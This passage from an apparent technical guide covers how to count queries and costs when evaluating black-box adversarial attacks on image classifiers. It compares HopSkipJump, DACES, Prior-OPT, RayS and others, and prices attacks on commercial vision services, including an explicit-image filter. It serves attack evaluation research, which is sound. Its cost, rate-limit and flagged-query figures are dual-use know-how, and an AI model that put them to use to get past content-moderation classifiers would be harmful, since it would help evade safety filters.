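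If a defence takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, the attacker has made one query, however many times the model runs, because they submitted one image. If the attacker makes the noisy copies and submits them, as in the label-only version of NES, each copy is a query. Calls that fail without returning a label should be logged separately, because they give the attack no information but may still count towards a provider's rate limit.

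Restarts need an explicit counting rule because they can hide most of an attack's queries. If an attacker runs 5,000 queries from each of five starting images and keeps the closest result, the budget is 25,000. Repeating a run only to measure how much the results vary doesn't add to the budget. Duwe and colleagues averaged DACES over ten random seeds at 30,000 queries each, which gives a fair estimate for a 30,000-query attack. If they had kept only the best of the ten results, the budget would have been 300,000.

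Combinations of attacks raise the same problem. Duwe and colleagues calculate what an attacker could achieve on ImageNet by running five attacks on every image and keeping the closest result. The mean ℓ2 distance is 1.44 with all five attacks and 2.26 without DACES, but including DACES raises the total from 120,000 to 150,000 queries per image. Adding any fifth attack could lower the distance but not raise it, so the comparison overstates what DACES adds at a fixed budget.

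### Money and time

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues reported that Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 calls to its commercial detector of explicit images. Their label-only attack used a median of 2.7 million queries when it succeeded, which would cost $6,480 at that price. About half of the successful attacks would have cost more. These costs are hypothetical because they ran that attack on their own ImageNet classifier.

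Prices on other services are now lower. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* gave $1.50 per 1,000 images for labelling, up to five million a month. In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* gave $1.00 per 1,000 for the first million images in a month and $0.80 after that. The examples in Oracle's *AI Vision Pricing* use $0.25 per 1,000. The table leaves out free allowances and credits for new customers:

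| Provider | Price per 1,000 images | 25,000 queries | 2.7 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, 2018 | $2.40 | $60.00 | $6,480 |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | $1.50 | $37.50 | $4,050 |
| AWS, 2026 | $1.00, then $0.80 | $25.00 | $2,360 |
| Oracle | $0.25 | $6.25 | $675 |

The choice of attack affects the bill far more than the choice of provider. The highest price in the table is about ten times the lowest, while an attack that needs 5,000 queries instead of 2.7 million cuts the bill by a factor of 540. At Google's price, 5,000 queries cost $7.50. The services do different jobs, so the table doesn't show how the price of any one of them has changed.

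An evaluator pays for the queries on every test image. At the same price, running 5,000 queries on each of 1,000 images, or five million in total, would cost about $7,500. A test of 20 images with 1,000 queries each, the size of the Triangle Attack experiment on Tencent's service, would cost about $30. Because of this expense, tests on commercial services tend to be too small to distinguish between similar attacks.

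Rate limits set a minimum time for an attack. The HopSkipJump paper (Chen et al.) quotes a limit of 1,800 requests a minute for Google's service, at which 2.7 million queries take 25 hours. Google Cloud still had the same default limit in August 2026. Sending up to 16 images in each request doesn't shorten the 25 hours, because labelling is also limited to 1,800 images a minute.

Other limits give very different times. In November 2026, the defaults in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* ranged from 5 to 100 calls a second for most image operations, depending on the operation and the region. The same 2.7 million queries would take 150 hours at the lowest limit and 7.5 hours at the highest. Clarifai now lists 100 requests a second on its pay-as-you-go plan, but caps usage at 100,000 requests a month. With one image per request, the monthly cap would stretch the attack over 27 months,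 more than 2,000 times as long as the per-second limit alone would suggest.

Both Google and AWS let customers ask for higher limits, so a default limit is weak evidence that an attack is impossible. Estimating an attack's duration from the limit alone may also make it look too short, because many queries depend on the previous reply. If a service takes 0.2 seconds to respond, an attack that waits for each label can make only 300 queries a minute, a sixth of the 1,800 allowed. At that speed, the 1.2 million queries that Boundary Attack used on an average image would take 67 hours instead of 11. HopSkipJump would lose much less time, because it can submit all the probes in a round together and only has to wait between the steps of its binary search.

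### What surrogate models add

The query count includes only queries to the target model, so it leaves out what the attacker learns from a surrogate. *BlackboxBench* names CISA, which uses a surrogate, as the strongest decision-based attack in its comparison. CISA's lead is good evidence of what an attacker with a suitable surrogate can do, but weaker evidence that CISA makes better use of each label the target returns than an attack with no surrogate.

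In each round of Prior-OPT, for example, Ma and colleagues run a binary search on every surrogate to find its decision boundary along the current direction. They then calculate the surrogate's gradient there and use it as one of the directions to test on the target. This extra work on the surrogates takes computing time but no queries to the target.

The benefit depends on which surrogates the attacker has. These are mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on two ImageNet models, where Sign-OPT is the version without surrogates:

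| Attack | ResNet-101, 1,000 queries | ResNet-101, 10,000 queries | Swin Transformer, 1,000 queries | Swin Transformer, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 37.2 | 4.8 | 86.4 | 9.9 |
| Prior-OPT, 1 surrogate | 18.4 | 2.2 | 69.4 | 9.6 |
| Prior-OPT, 2 surrogates | 17.4 | 2.0 | 41.2 | 4.9 |
| Prior-OPT, 5 surrogates | 15.6 | 1.6 | 37.7 | 2.6 |

At 10,000 queries, one surrogate reduced the distance by 55% on the ResNet-101 but by only 3% on the Swin Transformer. This surrogate was apparently a ResNet-50 in both cases, which closely resembles the ResNet-101 but differs greatly in design from the Swin Transformer. Adding a second surrogate, apparently a transformer, halved the distance on the Swin Transformer. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design may therefore get much less help from surrogates than the best results suggest.

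*BlackboxBench* reports that adversarial images transfer better between models trained with the same strategy. When Ma and colleagues attacked models trained to resist attacks, they used surrogates trained the same way. This is a reasonable test of a well-informed attacker, but someone attacking an unfamiliar service would have to guess how its model was trained.

A surrogate can even make the final result worse. In targeted attacks on a vision transformer, Prior-OPT with two surrogates had a slightly smaller mean distance than Sign-OPT at 1,000 queries (53.4 against 55.9), but a much larger one at 20,000 (12.7 against 8.3). One possible reason is that the direction that leads to the target class on the target model may not lead there on the surrogate. In that case Ma and colleagues have to choose a different target class for the surrogate, which may make its gradient less relevant.

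The effort needed to obtain a surrogate also varies. Anyone can download a trained ImageNet classifier, but for a private task the attacker may have to collect images and train a model. Ilyas and colleagues mention training a substitute that imitates the target. If the target supplies the training labels, those are queries and belong in the total. For example, 100,000 labels spread over attacks on 1,000 images add 100 queries per image, but an attacker altering only one image has to count all 100,000.

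The fairest comparison separates attacks that use surrogates from those that don't. For each attack that uses them, the evaluator should report the surrogates, their training data, and the number of target queries used to train them.

### Running time and consistency

Two attacks with the same query count can take very different amounts of time. Duwe and colleagues compared DACES with Triangle Attack, HopSkipJump, CGBA (which searches along a semicircle), and (1+1)-CMA-ES (an older evolutionary attack that tries one new image at a time). They ran each attack for 30,000 queries per image and timed all but HopSkipJump on the same graphics processor.

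They summarise distance by the area under the distance-query curve. Dividing this area by 30,000 gives roughly the average ℓ2 distance during the run, which is easier to interpret. The table shows that average for three ImageNet models and for all seven they tested, with the running time per image:

| Attack | ResNet-101 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | All seven models | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
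| DACES | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 25.0 |
| HopSkipJump | 4.3 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 6.2 | not comparable |
| CGBA | 14.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 75.2 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 7.3 | 5.4 | 12.7 | 8.5 | 300.5 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.8 | 5.4 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 126.0 |

The older evolutionary attack took twelve times as long as DACES for the same number of queries. Much of the difference probably comes from batching, since a GPU can classify 23 images almost as quickly as one. Running times depend on the program and hardware as well as the method. The HopSkipJump program that Duwe and colleagues used ran only on a CPU, where it took 4,743 seconds per image on a ResNet-50. DACES took 4,332 seconds on the same hardware, about 9% less.

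Running time matters most when the evaluator has a copy of the model. On a remote service with a limit of 1,800 images a minute, 30,000 queries take at least 17 minutes whichever attack makes them, so the difference between 25 and 75 seconds of computing would hardly matter.

The table also shows that testing on one model can be misleading. CGBA reached by far the smallest average distance on the vision transformer but the largest on ResNet-101. DACES had the best average over the seven models, although it came first on only four. A test on VGG-16 alone would have ranked it third.

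DACES loses its advantage on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. In Duwe and colleagues' own results, it ranks third of five there by mean area, behind CGBA and HopSkipJump. Their claim that it has the best average performance on both datasets is therefore wrong for CIFAR-100 by this measure. HopSkipJump was clearly best on three of the four CIFAR-100 models, but did so badly on the fourth, a vision transformer, that CGBA had the better mean.

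Duwe and colleagues also tuned DACES with automatic configuration software but ran the other attacks with their original settings, so some of its lead may come from the tuning. The budget of 30,000 queries per image leaves out this tuning too, which uses target queries if the attacker has to do it on the target.

### When some queries cost more

A filter for prohibited images may make some queries more expensive than others. When the classifier puts an image in a prohibited category, it flags the query, and the operator may respond by restricting the account. Debenedetti and colleagues include this in the total:

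total cost = all queries × base cost + flagged queries × extra cost

Every query incurs the base cost, and a flagged query also incurs the extra cost. If the base cost is $0.001 and the extra cost is $0.01, then 1,000 queries, 500 of them flagged, cost $1 + $5 = $6.

Debenedetti and colleagues counted flagged queries for several attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, treating the clean image's label as the prohibited category. The flagged share ranged from 50% to 84% across attacks. To reach a median ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, HopSkipJump used 3,591 queries, 1,789 of them flagged, and RayS used 328, 244 of them flagged.

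The gap between the two attacks depends on how large the extra cost is compared with the base cost. The table gives total costs in units of the base cost:

| Extra cost / base cost | HopSkipJump | RayS | HopSkipJump / RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,591 | 328 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 5,380 | 572 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 21,481 | 2,768 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 182,491 | 24,728 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,792,591 | 244,328 | 7.3 |

RayS has a lower total cost than HopSkipJump at every cost ratio, but its relative advantage shrinks as the extra cost of a flagged query rises, because 74% of its queries are flagged, compared with 50% for HopSkipJump. When that extra cost is very large, flagged queries make up nearly all of the total, and HopSkipJump's total cost divided by RayS's approaches 1,789/244, or 7.3. The absolute difference grows from 3,263 units in the first row to about 1.5 million in the last.

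The effect is stronger for OPT and Boundary Attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues compared at a median ℓ2 distance of 10. OPT needed 9,731 queries, of which 4,975 were flagged, and Boundary Attack needed 4,555, of which 3,843 were flagged. OPT therefore made 2.1 times as many queries in total but only 1.3 times as many flagged queries, so its disadvantage is smaller if flagged queries count for much more than the rest.

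If one attack makes fewer queries in total and another makes fewer flagged ones, which attack costs less can depend on the extra cost of a flagged query. Suppose attack A makes 2,000 queries, 500 of them flagged, and attack B makes 1,000, 700 of them flagged. A makes 1,000 more queries but 200 fewer flagged ones, so the two attacks cost the same when the extra cost of a flagged query is five times the base cost of a query. B costs less below that ratio, and A costs less above it. No such reversal occurs among the existing attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues compared at the same distance, because those that made fewer queries in total also made fewer flagged ones.

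The right ratio is often unknown and differs between systems, so Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts and letting readers supply their own costs. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) allows any ratio but uses the full cost of a flagged query rather than the extra cost, so an extra cost of 10 in the table corresponds to 11 in its notation.

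The formula assumes that every flagged query adds the same amount. If an operator suspends an account after the tenth violation, nearly all of the cost may come from the tenth flagged query. The totals in the table are also approximate because each combines the median number of queries with the median number of flagged queries, and these may come from different images. An evaluator who has logged both counts can avoid this by calculating the cost for each image and then taking the median.
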